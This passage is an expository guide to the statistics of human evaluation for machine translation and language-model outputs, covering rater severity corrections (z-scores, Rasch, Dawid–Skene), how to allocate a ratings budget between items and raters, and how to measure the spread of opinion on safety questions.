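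The method assumes that all raters have scored equally good material. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) shows how z-scores can shift when they have not. WMT is an annual machine translation conference whose organizers rank systems by z-scores of human ratings from 0 to 100. A rating of 50 has a z-score of 0 in a batch with ratings of 25, 50, 50 and 75. Its z-score is 0.39 in a batch of 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 in a batch of 25, 50, 75 and 100. The rater may have applied the same standards to every batch, and only the quality of the other translations may have changed.

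Z-scores can remove more than differences between raters, so dropping one system from the data can change the order of the others. Knowles tested this with WMT rankings from 2018 to 2020. In one type of evaluation, nearly every batch contained all the systems, and dropping the top system changed none of the 21 rankings. In another, raters scored passages from whole documents, so a batch could include only some of the systems, and dropping the top system reordered the others in 17 of 25 rankings. Many of the changes across these experiments were small, such as two close systems trading places.

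A shared set of items largely solves this problem. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, studied WMT raters who had all scored the same set of up to 100 sentences alongside their other work. If each rater's mean and standard deviation are calculated from this set, differences in those values reflect the raters and not the material. The shared set adds only modest work when a few people do most of the rating, but when many people each do a little, much of the budget goes to rating the same sentences again.

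Standardizing cannot fix every difference in how people use a scale. One rater in the study gave all 100 scores between 83 and 87, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. A z-score turns each one-point difference into 1.3 standard deviations, even though one point may be only six pixels on the slider. Rescaling also doesn't change the order in which each person ranks the items, so it can't reduce disagreement about that order. Among the English–Japanese raters, the median rank correlation between two people was 0.25, both before and after standardizing.

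### The many-facet Rasch model

Subtracting points breaks down near the ends of a scale. Someone who is usually three points below the other raters cannot give −1 to an item that they score 2. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989 and which examiners of writing and speech often use, avoids this by applying severity to the probability of each score:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

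Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score one step lower. The four terms on the right are:

- θ, the quality of the item.
- δ, the difficulty of the criterion. For example, high scores may be harder to earn for accuracy than for clarity. (Rasch researchers call the criteria "items".)
- ρ, the severity of the rater.
- τₖ, the threshold for moving up from score k − 1 to score k.

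All four are in units called logits. Suppose an item has a quality of 1, and the criterion and threshold are both 0. For a rater with a severity of 0, the right side equals 1, so the higher score is 2.7 times as likely as the lower one. With a severity of 1, the two scores are equally likely, and with a severity of 2, the lower score is 2.7 times as likely. A computer program looks for the values that best fit all the ratings together.

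Most readers find logits hard to interpret, so analysts often convert θ back to the original scale. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), which deals with essays by language learners, calls the result a "fair average". This is the expected score from a rater of average severity, calculated by multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding the results.

The basic model assumes that each rater is equally severe toward all items and that all raters are equally consistent. Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions, but *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that even the more flexible versions typically keep severity constant across performances and ignore the order of the ratings.

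Examiner A's marks show why constant severity matters. A averaged 1.10 points below the panel, mostly because A marked down answers with missing citations. Adding 1.10 to each mark would raise A's average on the twelve answers without that flaw from 5.50 to 6.60, well above the panel's 5.94, while the contested mark would rise only from 1 to 2.1. A Rasch model with a single severity for A would have the same problem in logits, correcting most marks too much and the low marks for missing citations too little.

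Sachdeva and Boudol explain in *Rating the Raters* (2026) that Rasch researchers treat a poor fit as information about the raters, the criteria or the concept, rather than a reason to change the model. One check is whether the thresholds rise in order. In a collection of 50,070 social media comments labeled for hate speech by 11,143 people, the thresholds for a five-answer question about genocide did not work properly, so its creators merged the five answers into two. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fits the model to human ratings of summaries, also checks how far the model's predictions are from the actual ratings and whether the model estimates quality precisely enough to tell the summaries apart.

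### Why raters must score some of the same items

Suppose one group of raters scores the first half of the items and another group scores the rest. If the first half gets higher scores, its items may be better or its raters may be more lenient. We cannot use the equation to tell which is true. Adding the same number to the quality of every item in the first half and to the severity of everyone who scored those items leaves each θ − ρ unchanged, so the predicted ratings stay the same.

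The manual for Facets, a program that fits these models, illustrates the problem with pairs of judges, where each pair rates a separate group of scientists (Winsteps' *Subsets.txt*). Betty gets the highest score, but nobody can tell whether she is the most able or had the most lenient judges. Comparisons within a group remain valid. Taking plain means does not avoid the problem, because it assumes that all the judges are equally severe (Winsteps' *Subset detection = Yes*).

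Shared items connect the groups, even if some pairs of raters have no items in common. P can be compared with R through Q if Q shares items with both, but each extra link adds error. In *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) found that when most performances get only one rating, results are most precise if all raters also score one common set. Giving every performance two ratings was even more precise.

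The overlap can also disappear after a study begins. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* describes plans that require raters to keep changing partners, which they may never do without close supervision. It recommends starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings arrive, while there is still time to reassign raters.

Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* recommends 30 observations for each element, such as a rater or a performance, and at least 10 for each score on the scale. Evaluations of language models can easily collect 30 ratings from each rater, but hardly ever 30 for each item. The statistical model may therefore estimate each rater's severity well but leave the quality of any single output uncertain.

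### A ranking that changed after correction

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI had published with its research on summarization. The data contained 6,312 ratings by 15 trained raters, who scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models trained in different ways, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

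Agreement was poor to moderate on the 371 summaries with at least two raters. Weighted kappa, a version of kappa in which larger disagreements count for more, was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. The researchers attribute the low values to skew, since most raters gave many 7s. Skew probably doesn't fully explain them, because 22.6% of the paired accuracy ratings were at least two points apart.

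Their version of the model gave each rater separate thresholds, so it could also detect raters who keep to the middle of the scale. Most raters had a severity near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also strongly favored the middle, and the researchers recommend reviewing that person's work more closely.

The researchers then ranked the systems in three ways. By mean rating, T5 ranked first, followed by a model trained on the news dataset's reference summaries and then by one trained with human feedback. Under a Rasch-type model without rater terms, the human-feedback model rose to second place. Once the researchers accounted for each rater's severity and use of the scale, two human-feedback models took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people. The researchers explain that severe raters who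 favored the middle of the scale, including Rater 10, had scored the leading human-feedback model.

This shows that the choice of scoring method can change which system wins, but it is much weaker evidence that the corrected ranking is right. Many summaries had only one rater, and some estimates for individual raters were based on few ratings. The researchers tried to include the system as a factor in a single model but could not estimate it, so they fitted a separate model for each system. A Rasch scale has no natural zero, and the paper describes no step that aligns the 19 scales, so part of the reordering could come from the separate fits.

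Another reason for caution is that most of the raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A severe rater would then have lowered every system's scores, so severity alone should not have changed the order much. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, which seems right. A stronger test would fit all the systems on one scale and compare both rankings with new ratings from a crossed design.

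### The Dawid–Skene model for categories

The Rasch model works with ordered scores. For categories, the usual method comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They wanted to estimate errors in patient records without knowing the true answers. Their method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the error rates, using each to improve the other.

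Suppose that raters X, Y and Z judge 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. All three agree on 60. X disagrees with the other two on 4 answers, Y on 16 and Z on 20. A simple version of the method, with one error rate per rater and both labels equally common, goes as follows:

1. Estimate the labels. The majority vote provides a first guess for each answer.
2. Estimate the error rates. X differs from the majority on 4% of the answers, Y on 16% and Z on 20%.
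3. Reweight the votes. On the 4 answers where X stood alone, either X was right and both others were wrong, which has a weight of 0.96 × 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.031, or the reverse, with a weight of 0.04 × 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.027. X's label now has a probability of 0.031 / (0.031 + 0.027) = 0.53, so it narrowly beats the majority.
4. Repeat. The new label probabilities give new error rates of about 3% for X, 18% for Y and 22% for Z. With these, the probability of X's label on the 4 answers rises to 0.64.

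The rounds continue until the estimates stop changing. Here, X's estimated error rate ends at zero, and every final label matches X's. X agreed with each of the other raters more often than they agreed with each other, and the method treats this as evidence of accuracy. With so few raters, the method can end up using only one person's ratings. Gao and Zhou limit how close an estimated accuracy can come to 0 or 100%, because an estimate that reaches either extreme stays there.

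The full model gives each rater separate error rates for each true category. This matters when someone makes one kind of mistake more often than another. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, 20% of the items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2, and three raters label one item:

| | Chooses 1 when 1 is correct | Chooses 1 when 2 is correct | Label for this item |
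|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | 2 |

The weight for category 1 is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and the weight for category 2 is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Category 2 therefore has a probability of 0.89, although two of the three raters chose category 1. This is partly because category 1 is rare. If both categories were equally common, category 2 would still have a probability of 0.66, because the first two raters often choose category 1 by mistake.

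Dawid–Skene can be much more accurate than majority vote when raters differ in accuracy. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested both on simulated raters, with three, five or seven votes per item, and found an advantage of six to seven percentage points. The advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points when no raters deliberately gave wrong answers. A simpler scheme with one weight per rater barely improved on majority vote. The simulated raters made their errors independently, as Dawid–Skene assumes, so the advantage may be smaller with real raters.

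Passonneau and Carpenter used the method on real data, in which online workers chose the meaning of each of 45 words in about a thousand sentences per word. Each sentence received up to 25 labels, and for 42 of the 45 words, 80% of the estimated labels had a probability above 0.99. These probabilities are likely too high, because the model treats errors as unrelated once the true category is known, but difficult sentences mislead many people at once. Kohli found that ten human labels were worth only about four to six independent votes, which suggests how large this effect can be.

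Gao and Zhou also describe a case in which the plain vote does better than Dawid–Skene. Half the raters are 80% accurate on one type of item and guess on the other, and the other half are the reverse. If the second type is rare, Dawid–Skene gives most of the weight to the experts on the first type, because they have the better overall record, even on the rare items where they are guessing. An evaluation with many programming questions and a few legal ones could fail in this way if programmers and lawyers rated everything.

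Dawid–Skene is also poorly suited to long rating scales. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the model treats scores as unordered categories, so it doesn't assume that a rater is more likely to confuse a 6 with a 7 than a 1 with a 7. The model also has to estimate two error rates per rater for a yes/no question but 42 for a seven-point scale, and many of those 42 estimates will be based on few ratings or none.

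### When the plain mean is good enough

In a crossed design, where every rater scores every item, severity cancels out when items are compared, so the plain mean needs no correction. If R had given item 3 a 4, in line with R's usual severity, item 3's mean would have been 6.00 and the plain means would have ranked the items correctly. To compare systems, each rater only needs to score every system's answer to each prompt they rate, and different raters can handle different prompts.

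Random assignment is a weaker safeguard. It keeps raters from being assigned in a way that systematically favors one system, but chance can still give one system harsher raters, especially when there are few raters. Correcting for severity is most useful when the assignment is uneven, severity varies widely and the raters share enough items to measure it. If they share almost none, collecting ratings on a common set of items will help more than any correction model.

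For yes/no labels from a small panel, majority vote is a sensible default. Dawid–Skene is worth using when each rater has labeled many items and the raters clearly differ in accuracy.

None of these methods removes a bias that the whole panel shares, so setting a pass mark still requires some items whose correct scores are known. A team that corrects its ratings should also publish the uncorrected means. If the two sets of scores rank the models differently, the team should first check which raters scored which items.

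## Comparing systems: more items or more raters per item

Most evaluations of language models are meant to find out which system has the higher average score. Noise in individual ratings does less harm to this comparison because it averages out across items as well as across raters. If a team can afford one more rating, it is usually better to rate a new item than to add a second rating to an item that already has one.

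### The error in a system's average

Suppose that a system answers N prompts, which gives N items, and that K raters score each item. The system's average can be wrong because it happened to get prompts that suit it, or because the raters made errors. Let σ_I² be the variance of true scores between items (T in the earlier formulas) and σ_E² the error variance of one rating (E in those formulas). If the prompts are a random sample and the errors are unrelated, then

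variance of the average = σ_I²/N + σ_E²/(NK)

NK is the total number of ratings, so for a fixed number of ratings the second term stays the same however the team divides them among items. The first term shrinks only when there are more items. With σ_I² = 1, σ_E² = 2 and 600 ratings, the numbers are:

| Ratings per item | Items | σ_I²/N | σ_E²/(NK) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.0017 | 0.0033 | 0.071 |
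| 3 | 200 | 0.0050 | 0.0033 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.0167 | 0.0033 | 0.141 |

The standard error, or typical error of the average, is the square root of the sum of the two terms. For the same total number of ratings, it is twice as large with ten ratings per item as with one. To match the precision of 600 single ratings, a team needs 1,000 ratings if it collects three per item and 2,400 if it collects ten.

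Collecting one rating per item works best in this example even though the raters are quite noisy, with a single-rating reliability of only 0.33. Noisier raters would make every row of the table worse but would not change the order. If ratings are the only expense, one per item is best.

### Scoring both systems on the same prompts

The difference between two systems' average scores is more precise if both systems answer the same prompts. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, write a score as the system's quality plus the prompt's difficulty plus noise. Difficulty affects both systems equally, so it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) relies on the same cancellation.

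Difficulty rarely cancels completely, because some prompts suit one system better than the other. If σ_D² is the variance of the true difference between the two systems from prompt to prompt, then

variance of the difference = σ_D²/N + 2σ_E²/(NK)

Suppose that the two systems' true scores correlate at 0.8 across prompts. Then σ_D² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, and 600 ratings per system give these standard errors:

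| Ratings per item | Different prompts | Same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.129 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.115 |

One rating per item is still best, but its advantage over three has shrunk to about 9%. A team that has another reason to collect three ratings per item therefore loses little by doing so, provided that both systems answer the same prompts.

### Yes/no labels

A similar rule holds when people's yes/no labels serve as the answer key, for example when a team wants to know which of two automatic graders is better at recognizing acceptable answers. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that for a large enough budget, one label per example gives the best chance of picking the better of two such classifiers. For small samples, Dorner and Hardt calculated the exact chances in nearly five billion settings, and one label was consistently best. They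 conjecture that this is true for every sample size.

A wrong label gives credit to whichever classifier was wrong. If 80% of labels are right, the expected gap in measured accuracy is only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the true gap. A majority vote of three labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the factor to 0.79, a gain of 32%. But with three labels per example, the same number of labels covers only a third as many examples, which increases the random error in the gap by a factor of √3, or 73%. A vote of three can never raise the expected gap by more than 50%, however poor the labels, so the gain is always smaller than the increase in random error.

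The proof assumes that labels are right more than half the time and that label errors do not favor the worse classifier. Dorner and Hardt give the example of a worse classifier trained on part of the test set. It may have learned the labelers' mistakes, and labeling more items once each could then make choosing it more likely. Majority votes can help because they remove some of those mistakes.

The rule also applies only to deciding which classifier is better. Reporting a grader's actual accuracy requires cleaner labels. With labels that are right 80% of the time, a grader that is right 90% of the time would match only 74% of the labels (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

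### When items cost money

So far, new items have been free. Let c_I be the cost of making one item and c_R the cost of one rating, so that the whole evaluation costs N(c_I + Kc_R). Multiplying this by the variance of the average removes N:

variance × cost = (σ_I² + σ_E²/K)(c_I + Kc_R)

The best K makes this product as small as possible. Multiplied out, it has four parts. Two of them, σ_I²c_I and σ_E²c_R, do not depend on K. The part Kσ_I²c_R grows with K and the part σ_E²c_I/K shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Solving for K gives

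K* = √[(c_I/c_R)(σ_E²/σ_I²)]

If an item costs 4 times as much as a rating, and the error variance is 2.25 times the variance between items, K* is √(4 × 2.25) = 3 raters per item.

Survey planners face the same problem when they decide how many households to interview in each area, since reaching a new area costs more than knocking on another door. *Wealth-related inequalities of women’s knowledge of cervical cancer screening and service utilisation* gives their version, which replaces the ratio of variances with (1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. For ratings, ρ is the single-rating reliability of one system's items. The best number of raters is then:

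| Single-rating reliability | Item costs ¼ of a rating | Same cost | 4 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.40 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

If the result is below 1, the best number of ratings per item is one. The lecture notes *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025) give the same rule for surveys.

Rough estimates of the costs and variances are enough, because the total cost changes slowly near the best number of raters per item. In the example where three is best, using two raters costs 4% more for the same precision and using four costs 2% more. The increase is larger further from the optimum, at 33% for one rater per item and 40% for ten.

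For most evaluations of language models, c_I is small because running a system on an existing prompt costs very little. The time a rater spends reading a long answer belongs to c_R, because every additional rater has to read it too. Items become expensive when a lawyer or doctor has to write each prompt, or when producing one output takes hours of computing.

*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, plans for two people to judge each of 7,200 responses from twelve systems. At 25 judgments an hour, this takes about 576 hours, half of them for the second rating. The 600 responses per system come from only 100 prompts, each answered six times. If the only aim were to compare average scores, it would be better to use those hours for single ratings of answers to more prompts. The protocol's first proposed saving is to ask some prompts fewer times.

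*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) plotted expected error against cost to choose between one and two raters per input. Crowd workers helped test explanations of what individual neurons in a network respond to, at $0.004 per rating. Two raters gave the smallest error at most budgets with one method of combining ratings, but one rater was best with a second method, which started from another model's predictions. The team settled on two raters and 90 inputs per neuron, for about $0.70 per explanation. The formulas above do not apply directly because the goal was to estimate a correlation, but the best number of raters per input was again very small.

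### The number of distinct raters

One rating per item does not mean one rater for the whole evaluation. The first formula treats every error as unrelated to the others, which is wrong if a few people do all the work, because each person's severity is part of every score they give. Let σ_R² be the variance of severity between raters, σ_W² the rest of the error variance and J the number of distinct raters. If all J do equal shares,

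variance of the average = σ_I²/N + σ_R²/J + σ_W²/(NK)

Suppose that rater severity accounts for 0.25 of the error variance of 2, leaving 1.75 for everything else. With 600 items, one rating each and 50 raters, the standard error is 0.098. With only 5 raters it is 0.234, and collecting ten times as many items would lower it only to 0.225, because the severity term shrinks only when more people take part.

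Dividing the ratings unequally among raters has the same effect as using fewer raters. If one of five people does 60% of the ratings and the others do 10% each, J in the formula falls from 5 to 1 / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 2.5.

If the same people score both systems, each rater's severity cancels out, but any preference a rater has for one system remains. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that planners underestimate the budget they need when they treat each rating as coming from a new person. Reaching a significant result took more ratings in simulations that modeled each rater's behavior across items.

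Recruiting and training raters also costs money. *Alternative Solutions For Optimization Problems In Generalizability Theory* (Sanders, 1991) gives an example of an essay examination with a $3,000 budget. Each question cost $40 to set, and each rater received $80 for marking all the students' answers to one question. The best plan had 8 questions and 4 raters. Adding a fixed cost of $80 per rater changed it only to 7 questions and 4 raters, because marking used up most of the budget. If marking had been free and only questions and raters had cost money, the best plan would have had about 40 questions and 17 raters.

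In Sanders's design every rater marks every answer, so adding a rater means paying for another rating of every answer. Evaluators of language models can avoid this by giving different prompts to different raters, which lets them use many raters while paying for only one rating per item.

### A test with professional translators

The formulas assume that prompts are a random sample and that errors have a simple structure. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, checked the advice on real ratings. They used 181 documents from the 2022 round of WMT, translated into German by 15 systems and into Chinese by 13, counting one human translator in each language as a system.

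The raters were professional translators, seven for German and six for Chinese. They marked each error in a translation, chose its type and labeled it major or minor. A formula then turned these marks into a score for each segment, usually one sentence. Three raters judged every translation, which produced nearly 140,000 segment ratings.

Because every translation had three ratings, the researchers could simulate smaller studies by drawing subsets of the data. For example, they might keep one rating per translation for half the documents, rank the systems, and then repeat this with another random draw. A good design should give much the same ranking each time.

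To measure this, they simulated pairs of studies with the same design and defined the stable ranking probability as the share of pairs in which the second study preserves every significant ranking from the first. For example, if the first study finds that system A is significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D, the second must also place A above B and C above D, whether or not its own differences are significant.

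The measure is deliberately strict because many systems in the data were so far apart that almost any study would order them correctly, and these easy cases dominated less strict measures such as the average rank correlation. Riley and colleagues tried about a dozen measures, and all led to the same recommendations.

### One rating or two

Riley and colleagues compared studies with one rating per translation to studies with two ratings per translation but half as many documents, keeping the total number of ratings the same. The single-rating studies gave more stable rankings in both languages and across study sizes.

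The translators' agreement helps explain this result. Riley and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two people put the systems in the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. Two translators' rankings of the systems had an average tau of 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese on a single document, compared with 0.69 and 0.85 over all the documents both had rated. People who disagree a good deal about one document can still agree about which systems are better, because much of their disagreement averages out over many documents.

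Research on search engines has found the same pattern. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), new annotators rejudged how relevant documents were to search queries. They agreed poorly with each other, but the ranking of search systems based on their judgments was highly correlated with the original ranking.

### Who should rate what

Riley and colleagues also compared three ways of assigning translations to raters:

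- **By document.** One rater judges all the systems' translations of the same document.
- **Balanced by system.** Each rater judges equally many translations from every system, but they may come from different documents.
- **No grouping.** Chance decides who rates each translation.

Assigning by document made rankings far more stable than no grouping did, and for German it roughly doubled the stable ranking probability. Balancing by system also helped a lot, but generally less.

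Suppose, for example, that the error variance of 2 consists of 0.5 from severity, 0.5 from a rater's strictness about particular prompts (whichever system answers them) and 1 from everything else. Balancing by system cancels the severity part, and giving one rater all the answers to a prompt cancels both the severity and the prompt-specific parts. With 600 shared prompts and σ_D² = 0.4, the standard error of the difference between two systems is 0.086 with no grouping, 0.075 with balancing and 0.063 with assignment by prompt. Assignment by prompt halves the error variance, which lowers the standard error as much as a second rating of every item would, without any extra ratings.

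Rankings for German were more stable when all raters rated equal shares of the documents, but rankings for Chinese were more stable when a few raters rated most of them. Riley and colleagues attribute this to an unusual pattern among the Chinese raters, who differed more on single documents but agreed more on the overall ranking. The ranking was therefore much the same whichever of them rated a large share of the documents. When several raters shared the documents, each saw fewer, so their disagreements about single documents had more influence.

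The researchers nevertheless recommend giving raters equal shares of the work, along with clear guidelines and training. This is sensible, since a team cannot know beforehand that its raters will agree so well about the systems. The Chinese result also comes from only six people, in two groups of three that never rated the same documents. And if one person does most of the rating, any preference they have for a particular system gets most of the weight.

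Z-scores also made rankings more stable. The gain was often small when one rater judged all the systems' translations of a document and raters had equal workloads, but it was much larger when either condition was missing. For Chinese, z-scores could even make up for not grouping a document's translations under one rater. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because assigning translations to raters well removes most of the problem that z-scores correct.

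### How far these results extend

The translations date from 2022, before most translation systems were large language models, and there seems to be no direct replication on newer systems. Riley and colleagues warn that their raters were experts who knew the task well, and that results may differ with untrained raters, other tasks or larger pools of raters. With newer systems, the advantage of single ratings could be larger or smaller. It shrinks if systems have become more alike, which lowers σ_D², or if raters now find the remaining errors harder to judge, which raises σ_E². Neither change would make several ratings per item the better choice as long as new items are free.

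Like reliability, stability measures only consistency, so it cannot reveal a bias that all the raters share.

Later translation studies have adopted the design without retesting it. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) followed the assignment of Riley and colleagues, dividing the work roughly equally among eight professional translators for one language pair and ten for another. It still used three raters per translation, to measure how well they agreed. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) has raters evaluate several translations at once.

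Evidence from another field also favors spreading ratings out. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used collections of recordings and conversations that several people had labeled for emotion, and tested how best to distribute a fixed number of labels to predict the whole panel's labels. Spreading labels over many items beat concentrating them on a few in all 15 combinations of dataset and number of labels, and significantly so in 14. Extra labels for the same item also helped, but the second extra label improved predictions only a third to two fifths as much as the first.

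Zouhar and colleagues save ratings by collecting fewer for weak systems, whose precise scores aren't needed when the aim is to find the best of many. Their method first scores every system on the same few items. It then chooses the next system to evaluate at random, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With four systems, the leader gets 48% of the new ratings and the others get 24%, 16% and 12%. The researchers proved that this allocation is the best one if all the systems' scores are equally variable and mistakes are weighted by a specific formula that counts those near the top of the ranking most. In simulations based on a large translation evaluation, the method ranked the top systems more accurately than equal allocation did.

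The method never scores the same output twice, which fits the advice to use single ratings, but it is harder to combine with assignment by prompt. The systems end up with different numbers of items, so some prompts have answers only from the leading systems. Zouhar and colleagues correct for the difficulty of those prompts, but their model has no term for the rater. If the raters who work late in the study are lenient, the leading systems will benefit. A team that uses the method should still give one rater all the answers due for rating on a given prompt, and should have every rater score some answers from every system.

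### When one rating per item is not enough

A team with only 200 suitable prompts and money for 600 ratings per system can reasonably collect three ratings per item. In the first example, this lowers the standard error from 0.122 with one rating per item to 0.091. No number of raters per item could bring it below 0.071, because the 200 prompts are a small sample of everything users might ask.

This limit disappears if the 200 prompts are all the team cares about, as with a fixed list of questions a help desk has to answer. In survey terms, the team has sampled the whole population. *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* multiplies the first term of the variance by 1 minus the share of the population sampled, and this factor is zero once every item has a rating. This leaves only rater noise, which more ratings keep reducing.

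A single rating per item is also inadequate for decisions about individual outputs, such as which answers to publish as models of good work or whether one answer is safe to show to a patient. In the first example, an item would need eight ratings to reach a reliability of 0.80. Measuring how opinions about an item are distributed also requires more raters. In the simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), the best number of raters per item for this purpose was almost always above ten.

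An evaluation with only one rating per item also gives no way to calculate how well the raters agree, so a careless rater or an ambiguous instruction may go unnoticed. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels for a small sample of examples at the start and using the disagreements to improve the instructions and the choice of labelers.

Keeping some overlap in the main study also adds little to the standard error. With 600 ratings, a team could score 550 items and give 50 of them a second rating. In the first example, this raises the standard error only from 0.071 to 0.073. Fifty pairs are enough to give a rough estimate of rater noise and reveal a serious problem with the instructions. If the items rated twice connect all the raters, they also help correct for differences in rater severity.

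## When the spread of opinion is what matters

The advice to collect one rating per item treats differences between raters as noise around a true score. On questions of safety or offensiveness, those differences may be the most important result. A majority vote records an answer as harmless even if a third of people find it insulting, and those people have not necessarily misread it.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) objects that much of the safety testing of chatbots has neglected how views of safety vary between populations. The dataset, whose name stands for "Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety", contains conversations with chatbots and safety ratings from a large and varied group of people. In the smaller of its two parts, 123 raters each judged all 350 conversations. The larger part, which *SimBench* (2025) describes, has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the US and India,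 with an average of 72 answers to each question.

In one of the 990 conversations, a user says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters judged whether this reply was unsafe for any reason, with yes, no or unsure as the possible answers. One person might find the reply considerate and another might find it cold toward someone who could be in distress, and neither would be obviously wrong.

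### What votes and averages hide

On a yes/no question, an item's mean rating is the share of raters who said yes, so it preserves the split. A majority vote discards the split, so an answer that 51% of raters call unsafe gets the same label as one that 99% call unsafe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the mean can also hide a split, because it is 3 both when every rater gives a 3 and when half give a 1 and half give a 5.

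Averaging over items also hides whether "unsafe" ratings come from a few people or a few answers. Suppose one fifth of people find every answer from chatbot A unsafe. Chatbot B gives an unsafe answer to one prompt in five, and everyone rates those answers unsafe and the rest safe. Both chatbots average 20% "unsafe" ratings. B's developer needs to find and fix the bad answers, while A's developer may have a product that works for most people but fails one group completely.

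### Telling opinions from mistakes

Even on sensitive questions, some disagreement comes from error, such as when a rater skips half the conversation. Having raters judge the same output twice helps separate errors from real differences of opinion, since someone who holds a view should give roughly the same rating the second time, while a mistake usually should not recur.

Correlations give a rough estimate of how much disagreement is stable. Suppose two people's ratings of the same items correlate at b, and one person's first and second ratings of those items correlate at w. Then b is the share of the variance that comes from views people have in common, w − b is the share from stable individual reactions to particular items, and 1 − w is the share from temporary causes.

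In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people gave numerical judgments of ambiguous pictures, and some repeated the task five months later. The rank correlation was 0.673 between people and 0.788 between the same person's two sets of scores. Lasting differences between people therefore account for about 0.12 of the variance and passing causes for 0.21, so roughly a third of the disagreement is lasting. This share could be too low, because anyone who changed their mind in those five months counts as inconsistent.

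The share of disagreement that reflects real differences of opinion varies a great deal between tasks. When the raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* judged similarity of meaning a second time, they gave the same score in 19 of 24 cases and never moved by more than one point. But two different raters' scores were more than one point apart in 18.5% of comparisons, so much of that disagreement is probably real. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, the Italian expert checked the same 90 descriptions for errors twice, and the kappa between the two passes was 0.66 for English-sounding phrases but only 0.19 for missing names. A second expert's disagreement about missing names would therefore have been weak evidence of a different opinion.

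*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes disagreement that largely disappeared. Annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later rescored 250 of the texts. Their second scores had a correlation of 0.678, while no two annotators' first scores had a correlation above 0.24 in absolute value. Each annotator's second scores also matched the other's second scores better than that annotator's own first scores. A lasting difference of opinion would not disappear like this. But the 250 texts included some on which the first scores had been more than 50 points apart, and large chance differences rarely recur, so agreement would have risen somewhat anyway.

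Repeat ratings cannot expose a mistake that someone makes every time. A person who has misunderstood the instructions will misapply them again and appear to hold a firm opinion. Asking for reasons can help. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to how one sentence related to the other, and explained each label. They then reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own. The review showed that errors are often mixed in with what looks like legitimate variation. Of the 153 "neutral" labels that were rejected, 92 were rejected only by other annotators and still accepted by the person who had chosen them. Some of these were probably persistent mistakes. Others may have been minority views that the other annotators outvoted, which this kind of research is trying to avoid.

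A team can also repeat the whole collection with new raters. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) reports datasets in which agreement was low, but similarly low each time. This suggests that the cause is the task rather than one careless group of raters. Similar overall agreement doesn't show that the same items divide people in the same way each time. To check that, a team would have to compare how the ratings split on each item.

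### How many raters it takes to measure a split

If a share p of all qualified raters would say yes to an item, and K of them rate it independently, the standard error of the observed share is

√(p(1 − p)/K)

For a yes/no question, p(1 − p) measures how much raters disagree, where p is the proportion who would answer yes. It is largest when opinion is evenly divided. It is also the error variance of a single rating, which the earlier calculations treated as noise to be averaged away.

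| Raters | Standard error for an even split | Chance that all raters agree on an evenly split item | Chance of missing a 10% minority |
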